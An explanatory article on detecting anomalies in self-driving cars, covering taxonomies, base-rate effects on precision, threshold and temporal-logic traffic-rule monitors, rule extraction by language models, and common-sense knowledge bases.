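# Rules and common-sense knowledge for detecting anomalies in self-driving cars, and why rules alone fail on unseen cases

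## What counts as an anomaly in driving and how detectors are judged

In a self-driving car, software decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. Anomaly detection means noticing when something in that process has gone wrong or is about to. An anomaly is an object, scene, sensor reading or manoeuvre that differs from what is expected in a way that may affect safety. Many researchers say "corner case" instead, and the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) uses the two terms interchangeably.

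A detector is any program that labels a moment of driving as normal or anomalous. In a rule-based detector, people write the conditions that trigger an alarm, such as falling below a minimum distance to the car ahead. A learned detector, usually a neural network, is trained on example data instead.

### Where anomalies arise in a driving system

The traditional design splits driving into stages. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, lists perception, prediction and planning. A control stage then carries out the plan.

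Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser distance measurements) into a list of labelled objects. The typical anomaly is a wrong label. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, gives the example of a vision system that reports a mailbox walking across the street. The "mailbox" may well be a real moving object that the system has mislabelled.

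Prediction estimates where everything on that list will go next, which works only while the scene makes sense. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which ran over her and stopped on top of her. A forecast based on how pedestrians walk does not account for a person thrown into the lane by another car. In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use the crash to show how much safety depends on rare scenes.

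Planning sets a car's path and speed, and a bad plan leads to a dangerous manoeuvre. In 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Other Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. That November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

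The controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, using measurements of the vehicle's speed and acceleration. If a speed sensor sticks at zero while the car is moving, the controller may wrongly increase the throttle. Contradictory signals can also indicate a fault. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) count sensor malfunctions as anomalies, and one of their checks looks for severe rain reported together with a dry road.

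Research has recently moved towards end-to-end systems, in which one network maps raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Xu and colleagues attribute the shift to these systems being easier to scale and needing fewer human labels. Rules that check object labels can be applied to these systems only if the network also outputs such labels.

### How surveys sort anomalies

The most common taxonomy, by Breitenstein and colleagues, has five levels, and Bogdoll and colleagues describe each as harder to detect than the one before. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give definitions close to these:

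| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of an image | Overexposure across much of the frame |
| Domain | The look of the whole input, with ordinary contents | Fog, or an unfamiliar region |
| Object | A thing of an unknown kind | An animal absent from the training images |
| Scene | Known objects in an odd place or number | Far more pedestrians than in any training image |
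| Scenario | A pattern that unfolds over several frames | A pedestrian jumping out from behind a car |

Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to lidar and radar. They also added a "method layer" for anomalies that come from the software and its training data, as Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. With that layer, whether something is an anomaly depends partly on the system, so a tractor may be an anomaly for one car but not for another.

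Other schemes classify anomalies by who or what is involved, or by how a vehicle moves. Ji and colleagues draw a graph with three nodes (the car, other road users and the surroundings) and treat each link as a type of anomaly. A skid on a wet road links the car to its surroundings, while a crash between two other vehicles is a link from the other-road-users node to itself. In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) look only at how a vehicle moves, and label zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, frequent lane switching and tailgating.

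The meaning of a test result depends on which scheme is used. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) groups existing benchmarks by what they evaluate: spotting unknown objects, understanding accidents and rare events, or driving a whole route in simulation. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 datasets with labelled anomalies and finds a strong focus on objects and scenes. Good scores on those datasets are therefore evidence that a detector can spot strange things on or near the road, but only weak evidence that it can spot strange driving.

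### Rare, unfamiliar, illegal, dangerous

Writers on the subject often run together four properties that come apart in practice.

Rarity depends only on how often a situation occurs. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of a thousand nine-second scenarios from the "long tail", the many kinds of situation that each occur rarely. The dataset includes hand-picked hard cases, such as accidents and road closures, and anything outside the most common 80% of nuScenes, an older reference dataset. Driving at night qualifies because 88% of the nuScenes scenarios took place in daylight, and overtaking and changing lanes qualify too. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a dataset, but an anomaly detector that used the same criterion would be useless because it would raise an alarm whenever the car drove at night.

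Whether a case is outside the training data depends on the dataset. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as one where P(x, y) ≈ 0, where x is what the sensor records, y is its correct label, and P is the distribution of the training examples. They point out that engineers can therefore stop something from being a corner case by adding it to the training set. For example, fog no longer counts once a network has trained on it. This can also happen by accident. Large collections of ordinary driving contain unlabelled anomalies, and Bogdoll and colleagues warn that a detector trained on these collections may learn to accept the anomalies as normal.

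Benchmarks often use a cruder version of this idea, in which an anomaly is anything outside the object classes of Cityscapes, a widely used street-scene dataset. Others remove a class on purpose. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues describes one benchmark, BDD-Anomaly, that excludes motorcycles, bicycles and trains from the training images and then treats them as anomalies. Another, Vistas-NP, does the same with people. This is a fair test of whether a network notices objects it has never learned, but some of them, such as bicycles, are common on roads. In a third benchmark, RoadAnomaly21, the anomalous object may be in the sky.

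Whether a driving situation is illegal depends on the traffic code, which differs between countries, and whether it is dangerous depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A situation can be new without being illegal or dangerous. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish a "risky" scenario, which appears in training data and can still end in a collision, from a "novel" one, which is new but no more likely to cause a crash. They also note that one earlier taxonomy calls a traffic jam an anomaly, although the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell for limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

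Three ordinary cases show how far the properties diverge:

| Case | Rare? | Outside the training data? | Illegal? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in a costume | Yes | Often | No | Mainly if the car fails to recognise a person |
| A driver slightly over the limit, like everyone else | No | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| A car crossing a solid line to pass a stopped lorry | Fairly | Depends on the dataset | Often, with exceptions in some codes | Depends on oncoming traffic and visibility |

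A detector of unfamiliar objects would probably flag the costume and ignore the speeder. A detector built from the traffic code would do the reverse, and on a busy road it would flag speeders all day, which would be correct but of little use. The lorry is the hardest of the three cases. Crossing the solid line to pass it breaks the rule as written, but most drivers would think this reasonable when the road ahead is clear, and a car that obeyed the rule might wait behind the lorry indefinitely. Xu and colleagues object to a common driving score on similar grounds, because it heavily penalises leaving the road although a car may sensibly put two wheels off the road in an emergency.

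If an anomaly has to matter for safety, the costumed pedestrian counts, because misreading a person is a serious error. The routine speeder mostly does not count. Whether the pass around the lorry counts depends on oncoming traffic, which the rule about the line does not cover.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A detector can fail by missing an anomaly or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a normal case. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real anomalies. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. People easily confuse this with the share of flags that are wrong.

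The confusion is costly when anomalies are rare. Suppose that one clip in 10,000 contains an anomaly, and that a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 clips it will on average catch 0.9 of the one real anomaly. It will also flag 5% of the other 9,999 clips, which is about 500. Precision is therefore 0.9 divided by roughly 501, or about 0.18%. In general, with p for the proportion of anomalies, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

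precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Better recall barely helps, because even a detector that caught every anomaly would have a precision of only 0.2%. For half of the flagged clips to be real anomalies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal clips.

The formula also shows that precision depends on the proportion of anomalies, so a figure measured on a test set does not carry over to the road. On a test set in which half the clips are anomalous, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. The F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, also depends on this proportion. Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. It does not depend on the proportion of anomalies, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise a very large number of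 false alarms.

For Waymo's dataset, Xu and colleagues ran an automatic search for long-tail situations over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, using hand-written criteria and a language model that can interpret images. The search flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original driving. Treated as a detector, the search had a precision of about 30%, far better than in the worked example, because it flagged so little. Its recall is unknown because the reviewers checked only the miles it flagged, so any long-tail situations it missed were not counted.

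That gap is typical, because measuring recall requires knowing where all the anomalies are. Le and colleagues had 100 hours of unlabelled recordings, so they wrote rules to pick out likely anomalies and used those in place of true labels. Bastola and colleagues also label their test trajectories with rules. Recall against such labels measures agreement with the rules, so a detector isn't penalized for missing an anomaly that the rules also overlook.

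Scoring conventions can also make a detector look better than it is. Earlier work on dashcam video often rescaled the anomaly scores within each video to run from 0 to 1. This gives the highest-scoring moment of an uneventful drive the same score as a crash. A car on the road also could not do this rescaling, because it would need to know the rest of the video. Ji and colleagues dropped the step to get more realistic results.

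How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only saves a clip for engineers to look at later, 500 false alarms are a nuisance, but if it makes the car brake hard on a motorway, each false alarm is a hazard.

### Why researchers turned to rules

The rarity of anomalies, which makes precision low, also leaves a learned detector with few training examples. Ji and colleagues explain that collecting more is expensive because each real anomaly carries a risk of an accident. Anomalies also vary enormously across roads, vehicles and people, so a new kind can still appear however many a team records. One response is to train only on normal driving and flag whatever does not fit, but this brings back the problem that unfamiliar and dangerous are not the same.

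Another response is to write down what people already know. *Augmenting anomaly detection for autonomous vehicles with symbolic rules* (Chen, 2019), a master's thesis at MIT, starts from the problem that training data is incomplete. It proposes a store of common-sense facts, a set of driving rules and a way to update the rules as anomalies recur. Chen tried this on a model car steering among cones. Gilpin also combined rules and common-sense facts, in a program that checks whether another program's output is reasonable.

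General facts are useful because they don't require examples of their violation. "A mailbox cannot move by itself" applies to every mailbox, including those no camera car has ever passed. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a proposal for driving by common-sense reasoning, gives a similar example in which the car reads a speed limit of 35 as 85. Knowing that it is in a city makes 85 look too high, without the need for a dataset of misread signs.

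But people who write rules have limited foresight too. Le and colleagues call it impractical to list every hazardous scenario, and Bastola and colleagues write that purely rule-based methods often struggle with unseen cases, which are situations that neither the rules nor the training data cover. For example, a mailbox carried on a trailer moves down the road even though nothing is wrong with the car's perception. We therefore need to know both what rules and common-sense facts can detect and what happens when the car meets a case that nobody foresaw.

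## Driving rules written as thresholds and temporal logic

The simplest driving rule compares one measured quantity, such as speed or the gap to the car ahead, with a fixed limit. Traffic law also contains many rules about order and timing, such as the rule that a car must stop at a red light before entering a junction. Researchers usually write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. Someone has to choose the numbers in both kinds of rule, and a different choice can greatly change what the detector flags.

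### Thresholds on a vehicle's motion

Bastola and colleagues used threshold-based rules to label the test trajectories for their learned detector. The simplest rule, for tailgating, flags a trajectory when another vehicle comes within a set distance, regardless of speed.

To detect sudden braking, the program divides the change in speed across a window of frames by the length of the window. It then averages the result over a window of the same length to remove noise, and flags the frames where this average falls below a negative limit. The averaging hides short events. With a one-second window, half a second of braking at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, would register as only 3.5 m/s². A limit of −4 m/s² would miss it but catch a steady two-second stop at 5 m/s².

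The lane-switching rule marks every frame in which the vehicle is crossing a lane line. It then flags any stretch longer than a set time during which marked frames make up more than half of a moving window. This works well for a car that straddles two lanes, but it may miss one that weaves quickly and touches each line only briefly.

The zigzag rule is based on curvature:

k = |x′y″ − y′x″| / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2)

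The primes stand for rates of change over 40 frames, and the researchers set the limit by looking at examples. If x and y give the vehicle's position, k is one divided by the radius of the bend, so a 25 m radius gives 0.04 per metre. But the paper describes x and y as the vehicle's heading. A heading vector of constant length traces a circle as the car turns, so the formula would give the same value in every bend. The program presumably used positions, but a detector built from the printed rule could not tell a zigzag from a motorway curve.

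The sharp-turn rule has a similar problem, with larger consequences. It is meant to flag any frame in which lateral acceleration, a car's sideways acceleration in a bend, exceeds 0.8 m/s². Bastola and colleagues took that limit from research on passenger comfort, where 20% of people reported discomfort at that level, so it has little to do with danger. For a car at speed v on a bend of radius R, lateral acceleration is v²/R. An ordinary turn in town at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) with a radius of 25 m gives 8.33² / 25, or about 2.8 m/s², more than three times the limit. To stay under the limit, the driver would have to slow to 16 km/h.

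The printed formula gives a very different answer:

lateral acceleration = Δθ × v

Here Δθ is the change in heading, in radians, from one frame to the next. The formula does not divide by the time between frames, so its result is not an acceleration. The paper does not give that time. At ten frames a second, the heading in our example changes by 0.033 radians per frame, and the formula yields 0.033 × 8.33, or about 0.28. This is well below 0.8, so the rule does not flag the turn. It would flag only turns with a true lateral acceleration above 8 m/s², roughly where tyres lose their grip on a dry road.

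If the program includes the missing division, the rule labels everyday turns as anomalies. Without it, the rule labels almost nothing milder than a skid. The paper doesn't state whether the program includes the division, so it is unclear whether a detector's score on "sudden turns" mostly reflects how it handles everyday turns or skids.

Even a correctly computed threshold does not account for context. In *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection*, Sadhu, Misu and Pompili (2019) considered threshold rules adequate only for simple cases and gave the U-turn as a counterexample. U-turns are rare and their steering and pedal readings look extreme, but nothing is wrong. A steering threshold would need an exception for U-turns, and probably another for parking.

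### Safe distance and assumed braking

A fixed minimum following distance is too strict in a slow queue and too lax on a motorway. Chinese traffic law deals with this by setting two minimum distances for motorways. A car travelling above 100 km/h must keep at least 100 m from the vehicle ahead, and a slower one must keep at least 50 m. A driver with a 60 m gap is therefore within the law at 100 km/h but 40 m short at 101 km/h. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) turns this rule into a formula for a program that monitors a car's compliance.

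Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017 and which can also serve as a safeguard on a car's own planner, calculates the distance from physics instead. The rear car must be able to stop without a collision even if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

The rear and front cars travel at speeds v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a while its driver or software reacts. It then brakes at b_rear or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If d is negative, the required gap is zero.

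Suppose that both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, the reaction time is one second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The required gap then depends heavily on how hard we assume the rear car will brake:

| Assumed braking of the rear car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 36 m |
| 6 m/s² | 54 m |
| 4 m/s² | 91 m |

A car following at 60 m is safe under the first two assumptions and far too close under the third. The middle figure also rises from 54 m to 64 m if the front car can brake at 10 m/s² rather than 8. None of these values comes from the traffic code. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, note that the law does not clearly define maximum braking, which may change with the road surface. When they added a one-second reaction time to an earlier calculation of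 safe distance, they found many more violations than the earlier study had.

Time to collision, a simpler measure, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks a rule that time to collision must stay above two seconds, and applies it to forecasts of where each vehicle will go. In the paper's example, a car moving at 5 m/s is about to reach a fork. The vehicle in the left lane is also moving at 5 m/s, so the gap never closes. The vehicle in the right lane is moving at 2 m/s and is 5.5 m ahead, measured between bumpers, which leaves about 1.8 seconds. The car therefore satisfies the rule if it takes the left lane and breaks it if it takes the right. The forecast assumes that the other vehicles keep their current acceleration, so the result may be wrong if they don't. Time to collision also cannot detect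 steady tailgating, because two cars a metre apart at the same speed are not closing on each other.

### Rules about order and timing

Three temporal logics appear most often in work on driving. Linear temporal logic has the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within five seconds". Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to continuous measurements such as speed and distance.

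Esterle and colleagues write German motorway rules in the form "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds". They put exceptions in the premise, with a "not" in front. For example, the ban on passing on the right applies only if the car is not in an acceleration lane or a lane that splits off, and traffic is not dense. The code does not define "dense", so they set it at eight or more vehicles within 20 m. The code also requires an overtaking car to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. A court had set the difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and they used that for cars too. The code contradicts itself where a lane ends, because traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way, but drivers must also let each other in alternately, and the second rule is not written as an exception to the first.

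Many timing rules have the form "always, if A then B within K seconds". *ProbGuard*, a system for predicting violations before they happen, includes a traffic law of this kind: *ProbGuard* (2025) gives the rule that once the light is green and there are no obstacles, the vehicle should start within 100 time units. In symbols, with G for "always" and F for "eventually":

G( (green ∧ clear) → F[0,K] moving )

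Without the deadline, nobody could show that a car had broken the rule, because the car might still move off later. Rules that use "always" have the opposite limitation, since a live monitor can detect a violation but can't confirm that the rule will hold for the rest of the drive.

A monitor for this rule needs one clock and two states:

1. In the idle state, the monitor checks each new measurement. If the light is green, the way is clear and the car is standing still, it starts the clock and switches to waiting.
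2. In the waiting state, it returns to idle as soon as the car moves.
3. If the clock passes K while the monitor is waiting, it reports a violation.

One clock is enough, even though every moment the light is green creates a new deadline, because the oldest deadline always expires first and the car meets all of them when it moves off.

The formula can report a violation when the car is right to wait. Suppose that K is ten seconds, the light turns green and the way is clear. After three seconds a pedestrian steps out, and after eight the light turns red. The car rightly stays put, but two seconds later the monitor reports a violation. To fix this, we can let the obligation lapse when the premise stops holding, so that within K seconds either the car must move or the way must stop being clear. But the monitor can then miss a fault that an anomaly detector should catch. If the car's perception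 is faulty and reports a phantom obstacle for a single frame every few seconds, the clock keeps restarting, and the car can stand at a green light indefinitely without an alarm.

A whole traffic code needs many such monitors, and most are irrelevant at any given moment. Yu and colleagues therefore gave each article of Chinese law a trigger. A rule about lane lines, for instance, applies only when the car's outline overlaps a line. Larger rules call smaller ones, because overtaking includes a lane change and a lane change includes driving on a line for a while. A later version of the system, described in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), ran on a computer in a self-driving commercial vehicle and took about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation, which is fast enough to monitor the car as it drives.

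### How far a rule is from being broken

A yes-or-no verdict treats a gap of 49 m and a gap of 5 m alike. Signal temporal logic can also produce a robustness score, which is positive when the vehicle keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The size of the score gives the margin. For "keep at least 50 m", the score at any moment is the gap minus 50. The operators then combine scores:

- "not" reverses the sign;
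- "and" takes the smaller score, and "or" the larger;
- "always" takes the smallest score over the whole period;
- "eventually" takes the largest score within the time limit.

If the gaps in five successive seconds are 62, 55, 48, 51 and 58 m, the score for "always keep at least 50 m" is −2. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider such scores useful for vague laws, such as those that require a "sufficient" distance.

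These scores have two drawbacks for anomaly detection. Since "always" keeps only the worst moment, a brief dip to 48 m scores the same as an hour at 48 m. When a rule combines distance with speed, the score is the smaller of two values in different units, such as 3 metres and 2 kilometres per hour, and comparing them requires another hand-picked number to convert one unit into the other.

Scores also don't determine which rule to follow when two conflict, as with the lorry stopped beside a solid line. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car may break a lower one to keep a higher one. A monitor with such a ranking could accept a careful pass, provided the ranking includes the goal the pass serves.

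### Extracting rules from handbooks and laws

Writing rules by hand is slow, especially because even states within one country have their own. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules* (2023), Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas tried to extract rules from 15 official driving handbooks, 12 American and three Australian. Their program converted each handbook to text, picked out sentences containing "if", "then" or "because", and split each one into a condition and a consequence. It then reduced both parts to a subject, a verb and an object. A warning about blocked intersections became "if (self, block, intersection), then (self, get, ticket)".

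Only 67 rules, about one in eight, were usable as extracted. The researchers repaired another 205 or 212 by hand (the paper's text and table disagree) and set aside about 245 that had little to do with driving, such as advice on how to ask an officer about a citation. Some failures came from the file format. The Tasmanian handbook yielded no driving rules because its text came out with spaces in the middle of words. Other failures came from the wording. The program searched for conditional sentences, but the numbers and exceptions that a monitor most needs were often written in another form. Washington's handbook gives its speed limits as a list (20 mph in school zones, 25 mph in towns and so on), and Ohio's has "drive on the right half of the roadway except" followed by the exceptions. Neither contains an "if", so the program missed both.

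The rules that remained are also imprecise. "If (self, encounter, duststorm), then (self, reduce, speed)" drops the word "severe", and neither the handbook nor the rule gives a speed. One of the published examples forbids entry if the load is "greater than figure", but doesn't give the figure. These rules are reasonable summaries of what people expect of drivers, but somebody would still have to add thresholds before a car could check itself against them.

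Language models seem like the obvious remedy because they can interpret a sentence whatever its form. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes TR2MTL, a system that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into metric temporal logic. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses formulas drafted by language models to create dangerous situations for testing.

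Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested how accurately GPT-4.1 could translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. They used 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Their prompt had the model identify who does what, describe the scene including the assumptions the law leaves unstated, map this description to logic, and then write the code. A ban on using the oncoming lane to overtake across a solid line became a clause with seven conditions, including that the two lanes are adjacent and that the line separates them. With this prompt, the model got 75% of the rules right, compared with 60% when it translated the plain text with 19 examples.

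That is a difference of three rules out of 20, so the ranking of the prompts is uncertain. GPT-4.1 is from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. But even a better model could still invent conditions, because the prompt allows this when none of the 60 supplied conditions fits. A rule can never trigger if it uses an invented condition that no part of the car's software computes. Zin and colleagues leave the handling of invented conditions for later work.

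A correctly translated rule must also be applied to the right situations. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which features of a traffic scene each one concerned. On its own, the model found 96% of the relevant features, but only 19% of the features it named were relevant. For example, it linked any mention of traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks that the provision did not mention. After the researchers trained a short learned prompt for each of 227 scene features, the share of named features that were relevant rose to 76%, while the share of relevant features found barely changed. They then had the model list what a car must and must not do in each scene. Its lists scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with human-written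 answers, about twice the score of the best alternative. The lists are useful as a first draft for an expert to check, but too unreliable to use directly as a rule set.

### How often traffic breaks the rules

Once the rules are in formal terms, a program can count violations in recordings of real traffic. Several groups have done this, and ordinary drivers turn out to break some rules almost all the time:

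| Rule | Traffic recorded | How often drivers broke it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed limits, including minimum speeds | Congested Chinese motorways | 95% of vehicles | Yu and colleagues |
| Legal following distance (at least 50 m) | Congested Chinese motorways | 84% of vehicles | Yu and colleagues |
| Traffic lights | Four Chinese intersections | 9.9% of vehicles | Yu and colleagues |
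| Right of way when turning | Four Chinese intersections | 1.85% of vehicles | Yu and colleagues |
| Safe distance to the car ahead | Merging traffic in Germany and China | About 8% and 4% of the time | Esterle and colleagues |
| Safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes | Merging traffic in Germany and China | About one lane change in four | Esterle and colleagues |

The first two figures reflect unrealistic rules more than bad driving, because nobody can keep to a minimum speed of 100 km/h in slow traffic, and a driver who left a 50 m gap in front would soon have other cars in it. The traffic-light figure mixes serious and trivial cases. About 4.2% of vehicles ran a red light, but another 3.6% only stood on the stop line.

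American drivers don't always follow the rules either. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) used recordings from Waymo's test areas to measure what fraction of a three-second gap each driver kept. This gap is a recommendation and is stricter than many laws. Just over half of drivers kept the full gap, and almost 80% kept at least three quarters of it. Drivers kept to the speed limit more than 60% of the time and rarely exceeded it by more than a third. The speed figures exclude vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit, so the share of all traffic that speeds is smaller than these figures suggest.

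Automated vehicles can break traffic rules too. Jian and colleagues ran their compliance monitor at a national competition in China, where 20 automated driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. Of these systems, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, for instance by changing lanes across a solid white line. More than half failed to yield to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians at marked crosswalks. These percentages cannot be compared with the rates for human traffic, because the organisers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations and the percentages count the systems that committed each type of violation. They do show that many of these systems could not reliably handle priority and road markings.

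### When a broken rule points to an anomaly

A violation is evidence of an anomaly only to the extent that normal vehicles seldom commit it. In the figures from China, 84% of vehicles broke the following-distance rule. If we treat all the recorded drivers as normal, a violation of this rule makes an anomaly at most about 1.2 times as likely as before, even if every anomalous vehicle breaks it. For the right-of-way rule, which 1.85% of vehicles broke, the factor could be as high as 54. But if one vehicle in 10,000 is anomalous, even that factor gives a precision of only about 0.5%.

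Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for the RSS safe-distance formula when they examined 767 lane changes on Chinese motorways. Most of the lane changes left the car behind in the new lane less room than RSS requires, but only 33 clearly disturbed its driver, meaning that the driver braked noticeably or swerved from a normal position in the lane. RSS guards against sudden emergency stops, which are rare, so leaving less room is still a risk even though it is common.

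A rule violation can be stronger evidence of an anomaly when the car is checking its own behaviour. If its planner does not allow crossing solid lines, the car should almost never cross one in normal operation, so a crossing strongly suggests that it misread the marking or that the controller failed to follow the plan. The same violation by a human driver in the next lane would be much weaker evidence. For the systems in the Chinese competition, it would have shown little more than that the system lacked the rule.

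Setting thresholds from recorded driving is one way to bring rules closer to anomalies, and Yu and colleagues did this wherever the law was vague. Chinese law forbids driving "on" a lane line, but every lane change briefly requires it. In the recordings, 99% of lane changes crossed the line in less than six seconds, so they set the limit at six seconds. For the distance to a car behind, they chose a threshold that produced 160 false alarms and 8 misses in their data. Such a rule flags driving that is unusual on the roads where the data was recorded, but it is less closely tied to the law and, much like a learned detector, has to be refitted for other roads. About 4% of vehicles in their results exceeded the six-second limit, perhaps because curved roads made it hard to stay in lane.

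All of these rules also rely on the car's list of objects being correct. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed that the worst violations of the three-second gap were slightly more common than the trend predicted. Most of these scenes contained overlapping vehicle detections, a data error that makes the gap appear to be almost zero. The distance rule correctly flagged a problem, but classified it as a driving error when it was a perception error.

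## Common-sense knowledge bases as a check on what a car perceives

To check the car's list of objects, a program needs facts about those objects, such as which kinds can move. Traffic codes leave these facts out because every driver already knows them.

Common-sense knowledge consists of facts such as that mailboxes stay where they are, people can walk, and a storm can knock over a tree. An observation that contradicts these facts tends to point to a perception error. If an object labeled as a mailbox crosses the street, it breaks no traffic law, but the label is probably wrong. A breach of traffic law, such as a car crossing a solid line, tends to point to someone's driving instead, and the report of it may be accurate.

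A program often needs both common sense and knowledge of traffic law. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* gives the example of a car that waits at a green light. It is common sense that intersections have crosswalks, which cars have to pass, and traffic law requires cars to yield to people on them, so the car is probably waiting for a pedestrian. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model extra training in one or both kinds of knowledge, then asked it about causes in traffic scenes it had not seen. Common-sense training helped more than traffic training, and the combination helped most.

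### Stores of everyday facts

A common-sense knowledge base stores everyday facts in a form computers can read. The longest-running one is Cyc, whose builders have spent decades writing concepts and rules in predicate logic, a formal language for describing things and their properties. Gilpin and Ilievski say Cyc is hard to use in practice because it is proprietary and because real situations are hard to match to its concepts.

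Work on driving has mostly used ConceptNet, which is free. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a graph whose nodes are words and phrases. Each link between two nodes is a fact in three parts, such as (dog, HasA, tail) or (car, UsedFor, driving). There are 36 core relations, including IsA, CapableOf and AtLocation.

ConceptNet 5.5 has over 21 million links, but about 18.1 million of them come from Wiktionary, a multilingual dictionary, and mostly supply vocabulary rather than common sense. Many of its facts about how the world works came from volunteers on the Open Mind Common Sense project and from online games designed to collect such facts. Common words tend to have specific links such as UsedFor, but rarer words often have only general ones such as RelatedTo. This is a problem for anomaly detection, where unusual objects matter most.

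A node in ConceptNet usually stands for a word in all its senses, so "lead" is a single node despite having several meanings. Speer and colleagues accepted this because ambiguous words are easy to extract from ordinary text, which is ambiguous too. They built ConceptNet to help software process language, and tested it on tasks such as judging how closely two words are related. Ambiguity is a bigger problem in a safety check that draws conclusions from chains of links, because a conclusion can be wrong if a word changes meaning partway along the chain.

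### Default rules with exceptions

Most everyday facts have exceptions. A default rule holds unless a listed exception applies. For example, a moving car has a driver unless it is a robotaxi. *AUTO-DISCERN*, the 2021 proposal for driving by common-sense reasoning, uses the example of birds, which normally fly, and penguins, which don't. A program told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If it is then told that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove an old conclusion, whereas in classical logic new facts can only add conclusions.

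The researchers wrote their driving rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program can act on the absence of evidence. They had catalogued 35 rules when they published. In simplified form, the rule for moving one lane to the left is:

- *Default:* change lane if the navigation system calls for the leftmost lane, or if there is an obstacle ahead that the car cannot drive over but can swerve around.
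- *Exception:* do not change lane if the left lane is not clear.

A programmer can add another exception without changing the default, and the program can print the chain of rules behind each decision. The chain printed for one merge shows that the program treats the left lane as clear because there is "no evidence" that it isn't. If the cameras had missed a motorcycle in that lane, the program would have reached the same conclusion and printed the same justification. *AUTO-DISCERN* claims that decisions will be correct in theory if the rules and the input are correct, but a check on perception is needed for cases where the input is wrong.

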